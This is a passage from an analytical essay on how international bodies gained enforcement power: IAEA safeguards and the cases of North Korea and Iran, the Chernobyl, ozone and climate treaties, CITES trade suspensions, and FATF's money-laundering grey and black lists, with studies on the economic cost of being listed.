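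The Agency's staff then worked out which further reforms needed new consent from states. They judged that environmental sampling during inspections needed no new consent, and the Board let them go ahead in 1995. Inspectors wipe surfaces in a plant, and laboratories look for tiny traces of uranium or plutonium that show how the operator has used the plant. Other measures went beyond existing agreements, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol that states could sign to accept them.

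| | Agreements of the 1960s | 1972 model agreement | With the 1997 Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must disclose | Listed plants and material | All its nuclear material and facilities | Also uranium mines, nuclear waste, fuel-related research, and the making and export of sensitive equipment |
| Where inspectors may go | Every place relevant to the listed items | Strategic points on routine visits; elsewhere by special inspection | Also any building on a nuclear site at short notice, and other places to take samples |
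| Main weakness | Anything not on the list | Sites the state has not declared | States can decline to sign |

More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. The Agency gained new powers in 1992 by reinterpreting existing agreements and in 1997 by asking states for consent. Lawyers still dispute the reinterpretation. Rockwood argues that the 1972 text already gave the Agency the right and duty to check that declarations are complete. *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, calls this argument revisionist. It says the United States has championed the argument since the Gulf War, and that officials and states had understood the text differently for two decades.

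Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites. This supports the blog, though the Agency may have had wider powers that it did not use. The disagreement resurfaced in 2013, when the Agency described the next stage of its reforms. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* reports that some members then questioned measures in place since the early 1990s. American complaints about the WTO's Appellate Body are similar. In both cases, an international body quickly gained authority by interpreting a text, and some members never accepted that they had granted that authority.

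### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who takes it to the Board. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and call on it to correct the breach. Under the Statute, the Board reports the breach to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board decides by majority vote, so no single government can block a finding the way a losing party could under GATT.

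The Board can itself cut off the Agency's assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment, and suspend a state's membership rights. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) therefore slightly overstates the case in saying that the Agency has no authority to take action directly. But these penalties do little harm to a determined government. Serious penalties, such as trade sanctions, need the approval of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them. The Agency has firm authority at level 3 but depends on the great powers for most of level 4. This is still far more authority than exists for biological weapons, where no treaty provides for routine inspection.

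North Korea was the first big test of the reforms that followed Iraq. It joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the Agency demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

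Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration in less than a year, but the Council took another 13 years to impose a penalty. In May 1993 it only called on North Korea to comply, and China abstained. When the Board suspended most technical assistance to North Korea in June 1994, the country left the Agency. Later that year it froze its plutonium programme under a deal with the United States, which promised it fuel oil and two reactors. The deal collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its exit from the NPT the following month. The Board reported it again to the Council in February 2003. The Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

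### Iran: sanctions in 2006, vetoes in 2026

The Security Council acted much faster on Iran. An exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites there in 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. When Iran didn't, the Council imposed sanctions that December and added to them in later years. Russia and China voted for the sanctions. In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and unusually close inspection, and the Council lifted its sanctions.

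The deal included a way around the veto, similar to the WTO's reversal of consensus. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one permanent member alone could bring the sanctions back. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

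By then the inspectors had lost much of their access. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in bombing its nuclear plants. Iran then suspended cooperation with the Agency under a new law, citing the Agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran later readmitted inspectors to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones.

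The largest gap in the Agency's knowledge concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the type that bombs need, and the Agency treats 25 kilograms of that type as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran therefore had material for about ten bombs, though it would probably have enriched the uranium further before using it. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the Agency also did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the strikes began.

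Support on the Board for pressuring Iran has grown steadily. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* counts 19 votes for a resolution in November 2025, and ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026) counts 21 for the next one, in June 2026. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. China, Russia and Niger voted against all three resolutions.

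China and Russia can veto resolutions in the Security Council, so ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) judged new sanctions unlikely. They soon used the veto to block a panel of experts on the existing sanctions, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports. The 2015 procedure had restored those sanctions despite their veto power, but not the means of monitoring them. At a Council meeting on 27 October, Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, asked Iran for immediate access. When the Board met in November, he reported that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

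Iran blames the attacks for its non-compliance and says that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the American president threatens more attacks. The attacks can't explain the June 2025 finding, which came before the first strike and concerned questions that had been open for years. Iran's argument is more serious when applied to access since then, because the two countries that carried out the strikes attacked again in February 2026, and inspectors would be describing possible targets. The strikes damaged Iran's nuclear plants more than sanctions had, but because of them the Agency no longer knows where the uranium is.

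### Chernobyl: from guidelines to treaties in five months

Nuclear safety is a test of whether existing soft law speeds up the adoption of binding rules. In 1984 and 1985 the IAEA published guidelines on how countries should help one another in a nuclear emergency and what they should tell their neighbours about a release of radioactivity.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after monitors at a Swedish power plant had picked up the fallout. Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July and finished two draft treaties by 15 August. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The treaty on early notification took effect in October and the treaty on emergency assistance the following February.

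Few treaties have come about so quickly, and this was partly thanks to the Agency. It gave the drafters a text that experts had already worked on, a staff to support them and a conference that could adopt the result. But governments had been in no hurry to make the guidelines binding before the accident. Afterwards, even the Soviet Union, which had the most reason to be embarrassed, called for an international early warning system.

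The treaties also required little of countries. A country must report its own accident if radioactivity may cross a border and endanger others, and it should help others where it can. Neither treaty provides for inspections or penalties, so the notification duty is at level 1. Every country wants a warning from its neighbours, and Downs would expect countries to agree on such rules easily.

Rules about how countries run their own reactors took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it relies on them reviewing one another's reports on their own safety. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Switzerland proposed an amendment with stricter design requirements for reactors, but in 2015 the parties settled for a nonbinding declaration. IAEA guidelines had saved drafters time in 1986, and by 2015 the agency had been publishing safety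 standards for more than half a century. Governments had plenty of text to draw on, but the costs of stricter rules put them off.

### Why the Agency's powers grew

The period from 1957 to 1963 is good evidence that Soviet support made safeguards expand. The Agency already existed and the United States was already selling reactors and fuel, yet the Board could agree only on a system for small reactors. The system grew quickly once the Soviet Union supported it. Washington and Moscow also drafted most of the NPT together, and the Council could impose sanctions on Iran in 2006 because all five permanent members agreed. Disagreement among the permanent members had stopped the Baruch Plan in 1946 and blocked the sanctions panel in 2026.

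The need for foreign fuel and technology explains better than superpower agreement why Belgium and India let inspectors in, because a country that wanted American reactors had to accept the conditions. Fischer goes further and concludes that the effectiveness of safeguards has largely depended on American initiatives and support. Suppliers have less leverage once a country can enrich its own uranium, as Iran can. Bushehr, the one plant that inspectors could still visit in late 2026, runs on Russian fuel. That fits the supply explanation, though Bushehr was also undamaged, and Iran may have little to hide there.

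Fischer, who spent his career at the IAEA, argues that its inspections in the 1960s gave the NPT's negotiators a tested system to build on. This must have saved time, since the IAEA's Board approved the model agreement within about two years of the treaty taking effect. It is less clear that the treaty would have failed without an existing agency. Governments created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 1997 with inspectors from the start. Wasil and colleagues note that its designers modelled it on the IAEA, so a later body can borrow a tested method without first existing in a weaker form.

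The events of 1992 are stronger evidence for the value of a standing institution. Amending the NPT would have required the consent of a majority of its parties, including every nuclear-armed party and every party on the IAEA's Board. The Board could widen the inspectors' task at an ordinary meeting, months after their discoveries in Iraq. But it had also kept the 1972 limits in place for two decades, while Iraq built a weapons programme that those limits helped to hide. Inspectors learned how much they had missed only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

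## Environmental treaties: ozone, hazardous chemicals and climate

The IAEA's founders gave it a power to inspect and left states to accept inspections later. Environmental negotiators more often agree first on a framework convention, whose members then meet regularly to negotiate protocols with precise duties. The ozone and climate treaties both began this way. Developed countries had to stop using the main ozone-destroying gases within eleven years of the first ozone treaty. In the climate treaties, however, governments replaced the binding targets of 1997 with voluntary ones in 2015.

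### Why negotiators start with meetings

A conference, a secretariat and a science panel are useful before a treaty sets precise duties. Scientists can provide a shared set of facts, so that governments argue about costs instead of whether the problem exists. A regular conference can respond to new findings without a special meeting, and a secretariat can collect the data needed to set later limits. Bodansky and Diringer add that governments can try out a policy before deciding whether to make it binding.

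This approach is not always easier. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, points out that protocols come under the ordinary law of treaties, so governments still have to negotiate and ratify them. Governments also leave duties loose for reasons other than uncertainty. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, traced the climate negotiations and found that uncertainty explained the flexibility of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol well, but not the extra flexibility that governments added afterwards, when some used their bargaining power to get better terms. Governments that sign a vague treaty may be waiting for better science or may not want to pay.

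### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. These gases damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Experts met about the problem in 1977 and governments began talks in 1981, according to *Vienna Convention*, a page by the Turkish government. By then the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Meteorological Organization had set up a committee to assess ozone loss.

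Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. Under UNEP's *Article 2*, their main duties are to take "appropriate measures" against harm from ozone loss and to cooperate on research as far as each country's means allow. The convention created a conference and a secretariat but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

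The protocol limits each country's consumption of the listed gases, which it defines as

consumption = production + imports − exports

If a country made 100 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, imported 20 and exported 40, its consumption was 80 tonnes. The original limits, in the 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 2*, allowed a developed country in that position to consume 80 tonnes a year from July 1989, 64 from July 1993 and 40 from July 1998. Developing countries with low consumption could wait ten years longer to comply.

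### Tighter limits without ratification

Parties can tighten the limits on a listed gas through a procedure called adjustment. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote. In 1987, that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption. The current version of UNEP's *Article 2* replaces this consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice.

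This gives the parties more power than the opt-out procedures of WHO and ICAO, which let a government refuse a new rule. But this power applies only to gases already on the list. Adding a gas requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, gives the example of Russia. It had not ratified the 1992 amendment that added new gases, but it still had to follow the faster schedule that the same meeting adopted for the old ones.

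In 1990 the parties decided that developed countries should stop consuming CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The amended text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) allows these countries 25 percent of their 1986 consumption from 1994 and none from 1996, except for uses that the parties agree are essential. The original schedule would still have allowed them half of their 1986 consumption in 1998.

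### A trade ban and a fund

The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of the listed gases from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect in January 1989. They also had to list products containing the gases and ban imports of those. They could exempt a non-party if a meeting of the parties found that it was obeying the limits and had supplied the data to show it. The ban therefore put pressure on countries that ignored the limits, whatever their reason for not joining.

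Such a ban hurts non-parties more as membership grows. Suppose a country saves 10 units by staying outside and would lose 30 if every other country refused its goods. If the parties make up a fifth of the market, it would lose only 6, so it stays out. If they make up half, it would lose 15, so it joins, and the pressure on the remaining countries rises. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so non-parties faced a large closed market from the start.

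*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a conference paper, cites research that found the ban was enough to bring in several countries, and another study that disputes this. The ban was evidently not enough for China and India, which stayed out until the parties agreed to pay developing countries' costs. The 1987 protocol had offered these countries only technical assistance. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund with $240 million, at first on an interim basis. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

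### Russia misses the deadline

The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol left open how to handle violations, and the parties settled the procedure in 1992. Another party, the secretariat or the country struggling to comply can bring a case to a committee of ten parties. The committee looks for an amicable solution and advises the meeting of all the parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend a country's rights under the protocol, including trading rights.

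In May 1995 Russia gave notice that it would miss the 1996 deadline. It had met its limits until then, but Werksman attributes this to the collapse of its industry. Russia asked for up to five more years, financial help and no new trade restrictions. The committee treated the notice as a case Russia had brought against itself.

The parties decided the case that December without granting an extension. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* allowed Russia to export the gases to certain former Soviet republics, provided they were not for resale to other countries. It also recommended aid, but only if Russia answered the committee's questions. The decision did not expressly prohibit other exports, so the scope of the penalty was unclear. Some of the pressure for a stricter ban came from developing countries that competed with Russia to sell the gases.

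Russia objected and demanded a vote. The secretariat replied that by the parties' usual practice one objection did not prevent consensus, and the decision passed. Lawyers call this practice "consensus minus one". The parties to the Montreal Protocol took eight years to stop a losing government from blocking a ruling, compared with more than forty for GATT's members.

The parties formally found Russia in non-compliance for 1996. It missed further targets in 1999 and 2000, then stopped CFC production on 20 December 2000, according to UNEP's *Decision XIII/17*. edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reports that ten donor countries and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, paid the companies after confirmation that their plants had closed.

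Chayes and Chayes could fairly cite Russia as a country that lacked the means to comply and complied once it had help. But the help came with conditions, and Russia would have lost export markets and its donors' goodwill if it had left the protocol. Werksman expected the aid to matter more than the vague trade restrictions. With this case, the ozone treaties also reached level 4 without a general power to inspect. The parties relied mainly on governments' own figures and a few discreet visits by experts.

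### Climate: binding targets, then voluntary ones

Governments negotiating the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1991 and 1992 disagreed about binding targets. As a compromise, the convention gave developed countries the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels and required them to report on their programmes. It also scheduled a review of whether this was enough. At their first conference, in 1995, the parties decided to negotiate binding targets, following the model of the ozone treaties.

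The result was the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which took effect in 2005 and limited developed countries' emissions for 2008–12. Its compliance committee had an enforcement branch that could rule that a country was in breach and penalize it. In April 2008 the branch found that Greece's system for counting emissions was inadequate and suspended the country from Kyoto's carbon trading until November.

A country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 percent:

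next allowance = new target − 1.3 × excess

If a country exceeded its limit by 100 million tonnes, it would lose 130 million tonnes of its next allowance. But countries negotiated their own new targets, so a country expecting this penalty could hold out for a target 130 million tonnes looser. It could also refuse a new target or leave the protocol.

Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they had risen. In December 2011 it announced that it would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, before the enforcement branch could rule on whether Canada had met its target. Kyoto had no trade limits to deter countries from leaving. The United States had never ratified it, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment setting that period's targets took effect on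 its last day.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a binding treaty, but each country chooses its own target. Lawrence and Wong (2017), in *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement*, explain that a party must prepare and submit a target and pursue measures aimed at meeting it, but has no legal duty to meet it. The American government insisted on voluntary targets because it wanted an agreement that the president could accept without the Senate's approval.

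The Paris Agreement's compliance committee must be non-adversarial and non-punitive, the same terms that WHO's members chose for their committee in 2024. It can open a case if a country fails to submit a target or a required report, but it cannot judge whether the target is adequate or whether the country has met it. Independent experts also review countries' reports. The climate treaties therefore had level 4 authority under Kyoto and have level 2 and a narrow part of level 3 under Paris.

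### The United States leaves the convention

The voluntary terms did not keep the United States in the agreement. It left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, the date given in United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties. WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026) reports that the list included the 1992 convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the scientific body that advises governments. The United States gave formal notice of its withdrawal from the convention on 27 February, and United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives 27 February 2027 as the effective date.

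No country besides the United States has announced that it wants to leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention. The country sent no official delegation to the November 2026 conference in Turkey, according to ABC News' *What to know about COP31* (2026).

Most other governments still take part. UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), prepared during that conference, counted 163 parties that had submitted new targets. It put expected warming at about 2.6 °C if countries fully carry out their plans, compared with more than 4 °C in some projections from before the Paris Agreement. Cheaper solar and wind power explain some of this large improvement, and full implementation is an optimistic assumption when no country has a legal duty to meet its target.

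### Why ozone and climate diverged

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | 1985 | 1992 |
| Protocol with binding limits | 1987 | 1997 |
| Binding limits in effect | 1989 | 2005 |
| Tightening existing limits | A vote binds all parties | Ratification under Kyoto; each country's choice under Paris |
| Trade limits with non-parties | Yes | No |
| Response to missed limits | Aid, cautions or suspended rights | Penalties under Kyoto; none under Paris |

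Governments took about two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention to binding limits on CFCs, and more than five to get from the climate convention to Kyoto. Bodansky and Diringer suggest that the climate treaties may have deepened too quickly, before governments had learned to trust them, but their slower pace makes this hard to accept as the main reason for the treaties' difficulties. They also argued in 2010 that a system of voluntary pledges would not lock in a voluntary approach, but such a system has not led to binding targets in the sixteen years since.

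Differences between the two industries explain more. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even Russia's large output came from seven enterprises, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and factories in every country. Replacing CFCs cost little compared with replacing coal, oil and gas, and some of the companies that had opposed the Montreal Protocol later developed profitable substitutes. By the early 1990s these companies wanted stricter limits because they would sell more of the substitutes (*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*), whereas oil companies have no similar reason to want a ban on oil.

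Stopping CFCs at a border is also easier than restricting trade according to the emissions from making a product. Customs officers can test a gas cylinder or check whether a refrigerator is on a list, but they can't see how much coal a factory burned to make a steel beam. The ozone negotiators faced this difficulty too. They had planned to consider a ban on goods made with the gases but not containing them, but in 1993 the parties decided such a ban was not feasible.

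Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many products. They do little harm to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, less than a year after choosing voluntary targets in Paris, governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol with binding limits. The United States Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Governments could agree on binding climate rules when a few companies made the gas and had substitutes to sell. The protocol's fund and trade limits were already in place and must have helped, so it is hard to separate the industry's effect from the institution's in this case.

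### Voluntary consent rules that became treaties

Governments have also turned voluntary rules on hazardous chemicals and waste into binding ones. Under prior informed consent, an exporter may ship a dangerous substance only if the importing country's government has received information about it and agreed to accept it. In the late 1980s, governments adopted this procedure for pesticides and other chemicals in two voluntary texts, a code of conduct from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and UNEP's London Guidelines. They made it binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998.

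Hazardous waste moved from voluntary guidelines to a binding treaty in less time. The preamble to the Basel Convention, which governments adopted in March 1989, dates UNEP's voluntary Cairo Guidelines to 17 June 1987. Bodansky and Diringer date both the guidelines and the convention two years too late, to 1989 and 1991. The discovery of Italian toxic waste in the Nigerian port of Koko in 1988 caused an international scandal that gave governments a reason to hurry, and negotiators already had a procedure in the guidelines that they could copy.

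The Basel Convention bans trade in hazardous waste with non-parties, so exporters have a reason to want their governments to join. The Rotterdam Convention's parties could not agree on a compliance committee until 2019, when they gave up on consensus and voted to create one. The committee can offer advice and issue statements of concern, but it cannot impose penalties. Parties still need consensus to add a chemical to the convention's list, and a few governments have repeatedly kept chrysotile asbestos off it since 2006.

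Governments made consent binding fairly easily, which would not surprise Downs. An exporting country has to share information and respect a refusal, but it can keep making the chemical and sell it to any country that accepts it. These treaties are good evidence that voluntary rules can become law, but much weaker evidence that such rules lead to demanding duties or to penalties.

Some voluntary rules work without becoming treaties. Bodansky and Diringer credit a UN General Assembly measure with greatly reducing the use of huge drift nets on the high seas. They do not mention that the United States had threatened trade sanctions against countries that kept using the nets.

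### CITES and trade suspensions

CITES, the wildlife trade convention of 1973, required permits from the start but had no procedure for dealing with countries that issued them carelessly. Its standing committee took on that task through a series of its own decisions and eventually began to recommend trade suspensions. The secretariat also regularly checks whether members' laws are good enough to carry out the convention.

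These suspensions are legal because the treaty lets each member adopt stricter rules of its own. A government that follows the committee's recommendation is using a right it already had, and the committee's role is to get many governments to use it at once. In 1991 the committee recommended that members stop wildlife trade with Thailand, which passed a new wildlife law the following year. Italy, a rich country with a large leather industry, faced a suspension in 1992.

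GATT's members and ICAO had also added to their powers without amending a treaty, but CITES went further by adding a penalty. Its members could accept this because a country can stop buying another's orchids or snakeskins without much harm to its own economy. Few governments would follow a similar recommendation about oil or steel as readily.

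## Money laundering: the Financial Action Task Force and its lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has never had a treaty, unlike CITES, whose treaty wording let members suspend trade. FATF standards are soft law. Yet eleven years after its founding, the FATF was naming countries that fell short of them, and its members were telling their banks to take extra care when dealing with those countries.

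### From one report to regular inspections

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, set up FATF at its Paris summit in July 1989. The leaders saw money laundering, which disguises criminal profits as legal income, as a major part of the drug trade's financing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Summit Stresses Ecological Threat*. They wanted recommendations by April 1990. Experts from 15 countries, all of them rich, worked on the report, which Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, dates to 19 April 1990.

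The report contained 40 recommendations, including that governments make money laundering a crime and that banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. FATF has revised the recommendations several times and extended its standards to terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. Most governments have since written much of this into national law, so banks must obey rules that their governments had no general treaty duty to adopt.

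In the early 1990s FATF members began to inspect one another. In these inspections, called mutual evaluations, officials from other countries study a country's laws, interview its regulators, police and bankers, and rate how well it meets the standards. FATF reached level 2 within a few years, while ICAO and the IMO each took more than fifty. Its task was easier because it needed agreement from only a few governments with similar banking systems, rather than from a worldwide membership.

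### The list of 2000

FATF's inspections of its members did nothing about money laundering in other countries. In 1998 the G7 finance ministers complained that some offshore centres still offered excessive banking secrecy and let criminals use shell companies, and asked FATF for remedies. FATF reviewed 29 countries and territories, and in June 2000 it named 15 of them, all non-members, as non-cooperative, including the Bahamas, Israel, Liechtenstein and Russia. The G7 ministers (2000) announced that they and other FATF members were advising their banks to look more closely at transactions involving the listed places.

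Seven of the 15 governments reacted quickly and had passed most or all of the laws FATF wanted by February 2001, according to a progress report by FATF (2001). FATF at first kept them on the list because it also wanted to see banks reporting suspicious transactions and police investigating them. In December 2001 it asked members to take countermeasures against Nauru, a Pacific island state that had licensed hundreds of banks with no real offices. With that request, FATF used level 4 authority twelve years after its founding.

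FATF made eight more listings in 2001 and none afterwards, according to its *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*. The IMF and the World Bank had been asking for a more cooperative process. In 2002 they agreed to help assess countries against the standards for a trial period, on condition that FATF added no names to the list during that time. The last country left the list in October 2006. A year later FATF began a new review process, which covers both members and non-members and produces the two lists in use today.

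### Monaco's way on and off the grey list

The "grey list" names countries that have promised to correct serious failings under FATF's supervision. The "black list" is for the worst cases. In October 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that FATF wanted countermeasures against the first two. For Myanmar it asked only for enhanced due diligence, in which banks make extra checks on customers and the source of their money.

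FATF usually reviews a country for possible listing because of a poor evaluation. Assessors rate the country's laws against the 40 recommendations and its results against 11 goals, such as whether the authorities prosecute launderers. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, failing 20 recommendations or getting a low rating on six of the 11 goals is enough to start a review. A member can also nominate a country that it considers a particular risk. The United States nominated Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022.

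Moneyval, the regional body for much of Europe, published its evaluation of Monaco in January 2023. It found serious weaknesses in how Monaco investigated money laundering and confiscated criminal profits. Monaco then had a one-year observation period to fix them before FATF could list it. FATF judged Monaco's progress insufficient and put the country on the grey list in June 2024.

The government committed to an action plan that required it, for instance, to seek the seizure of more criminal assets abroad and give its investigators and prosecutors more resources. FATF reviews such plans at its meetings in February, June and October. Tanti (2026), in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, reported that FATF gave Monaco's reforms a preliminary pass in June 2026, but assessors still had to visit and confirm that the changes would last. Brodie (2026), in *Monaco finally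 exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*, reported Monaco's removal from the list on 30 October, almost four years after the evaluation.

Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo left the list at the same meeting. The list now has 18 names, down from 22 in June (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). Vietnam stayed on with a warning about slow reform, according to The Star's *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes* (2026).

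### How banks turn a listing into a cost

The European Union and the United Kingdom use both FATF lists in their own rules (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025), although FATF itself does not tell banks to avoid grey-listed countries or to apply enhanced due diligence to all of them. The EU added Monaco to its list of high-risk countries in June 2025, which required European banks to make extra checks on business there.

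Most of the damage from being listed comes through correspondent banking. A bank in a small country can't usually make dollar payments itself, so it keeps an account with a large bank in a financial centre. The large bank answers to its home regulator for the payments made through that account, and mistakes are expensive. HSBC agreed to pay American authorities 1.9 billion dollars in 2012, after Mexican drug cartels had laundered money through the bank.

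Suppose a New York bank earns $80,000 a year from such an account and spends $50,000 checking it for money laundering. If a listing doubles that spending to $100,000, the bank loses $20,000 a year and will raise its fees or close the account. An account that earned $2 million would remain profitable with the same checks. Small and poor countries are therefore likely to lose services first, whether or not their banks handle more dirty money.

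### Evidence on laws and capital

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) calls this mechanism market enforcement. She expects it to work when investors trust the organisation's judgement and the countries it monitors compete for capital. She tested this by comparing how soon listed and unlisted countries criminalised terrorist financing in line with FATF's standards. Listed countries acted sooner, and the difference was larger for countries more closely tied to world markets.

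By FATF's own count, 85 of the 112 countries and territories it had publicly identified by October 2024 had made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. The figures can't show how many would have reformed anyway, and FATF itself decides when a reform is good enough.

The largest estimate of the economic cost comes from two researchers at the IMF. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, collected quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Gaps in the data left 81 countries for the main analysis, 28 of which FATF had listed. In simplified form, they estimated

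capital inflow = β × listed + controls + country effect + error

where inflow is a percentage of GDP, "listed" equals 1 in the quarters around a listing and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect of the listing. They had 2,842 possible controls, far too many for an ordinary regression. They therefore used lasso, a method that drops variables which add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find what predicts capital inflows and again to find what predicts a listing, and then put both sets of variables into an ordinary regression.

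The estimate for β was −7.6 percent of GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −10.5 to −4.6, so a country with a quarterly GDP of 10 billion dollars would receive about 760 million dollars less foreign capital in a quarter. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 percent of GDP.

Kida and Paetzold also summarise earlier work by Kudrle, Farias and de Almeida, Balakina and colleagues, Collin and colleagues, and Morse, most of which found a smaller effect. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a more recent study from the Inter-American Development Bank, combined banking, capital-flow and currency data and also found a smaller effect.

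| Study | Data | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–07 | Little systematic effect on bank flows |
| Farias and de Almeida | 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries, 7 of them listed, 2000–06 | Foreign direct investment down 0.3–0.4 percent of GDP |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126 countries, 29 of them listed, 2000–15 | More bank outflows, no clear effect on inflows |
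| Collin and colleagues | Payments over the SWIFT network, 2004–14 | 7–10 percent fewer payments received |
| Morse | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–15 | Bank inflows down 15–16 percent |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 countries, 28 of them listed, 2000–17 | Capital inflows down 7.6 percent of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking, capital-flow and currency data | Inflows down 1.3–2.6 percent of quarterly GDP |

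The 7.6 percent figure is probably too high. Listings account for only about 0.7 percent of the observations behind it, and the estimate falls to 4.8 percent when Kida and Paetzold count only the quarters closest to the announcement. FATF also lists countries because their institutions are weak, and that weakness may deter investors even without a listing. Lagarda and Verastegui try to separate the effect of publication from what banks had already done during the evaluation, so their figure should be lower and may miss part of the loss. They found that removal from the list restored only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows.

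Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, report results that cast doubt on markets as the main force. Morse's finding about laws could still hold, because a finance minister who expects a listing to scare off investors may reform whether or not it would. Studies of listed countries also miss governments that avoided listing by reforming during the observation year. The threat may work best on these governments.

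### Double standards, unused laws and closed accounts

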